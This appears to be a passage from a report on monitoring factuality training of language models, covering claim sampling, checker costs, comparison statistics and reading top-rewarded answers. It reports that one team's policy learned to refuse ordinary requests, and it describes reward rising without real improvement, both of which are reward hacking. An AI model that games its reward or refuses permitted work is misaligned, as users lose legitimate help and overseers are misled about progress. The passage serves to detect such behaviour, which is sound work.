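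Checking a sample of claims costs less than checking all of them. People could label every claim on which the training checker and the second checker disagree, or a random sample of these if there are too many. They would also need to label a random sample of the claims on which the checkers agree, because both can make the same mistake. Automatic checking also costs money, about $2.60 per answer for VeriScore with commercial models in 2024.

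Comparing whole answers takes less time than checking every claim, but detecting a small difference takes many comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. It takes about 500 comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 54.4%, like Chen and colleagues', from 50%. The readers should not know which model wrote which answer, and they should see answers of the length that the policy will write.

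Reading the highest-rewarded answers takes a person a few hours, and it is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their policy was refusing ordinary requests. The reading has to continue throughout training. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave their policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a single reading at step 500 might have found nothing wrong.

If the training reward keeps rising while results from the second checker and the human readers show no improvement, developers should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the policy. They can then look for the exploit in the answers whose reward rose most.
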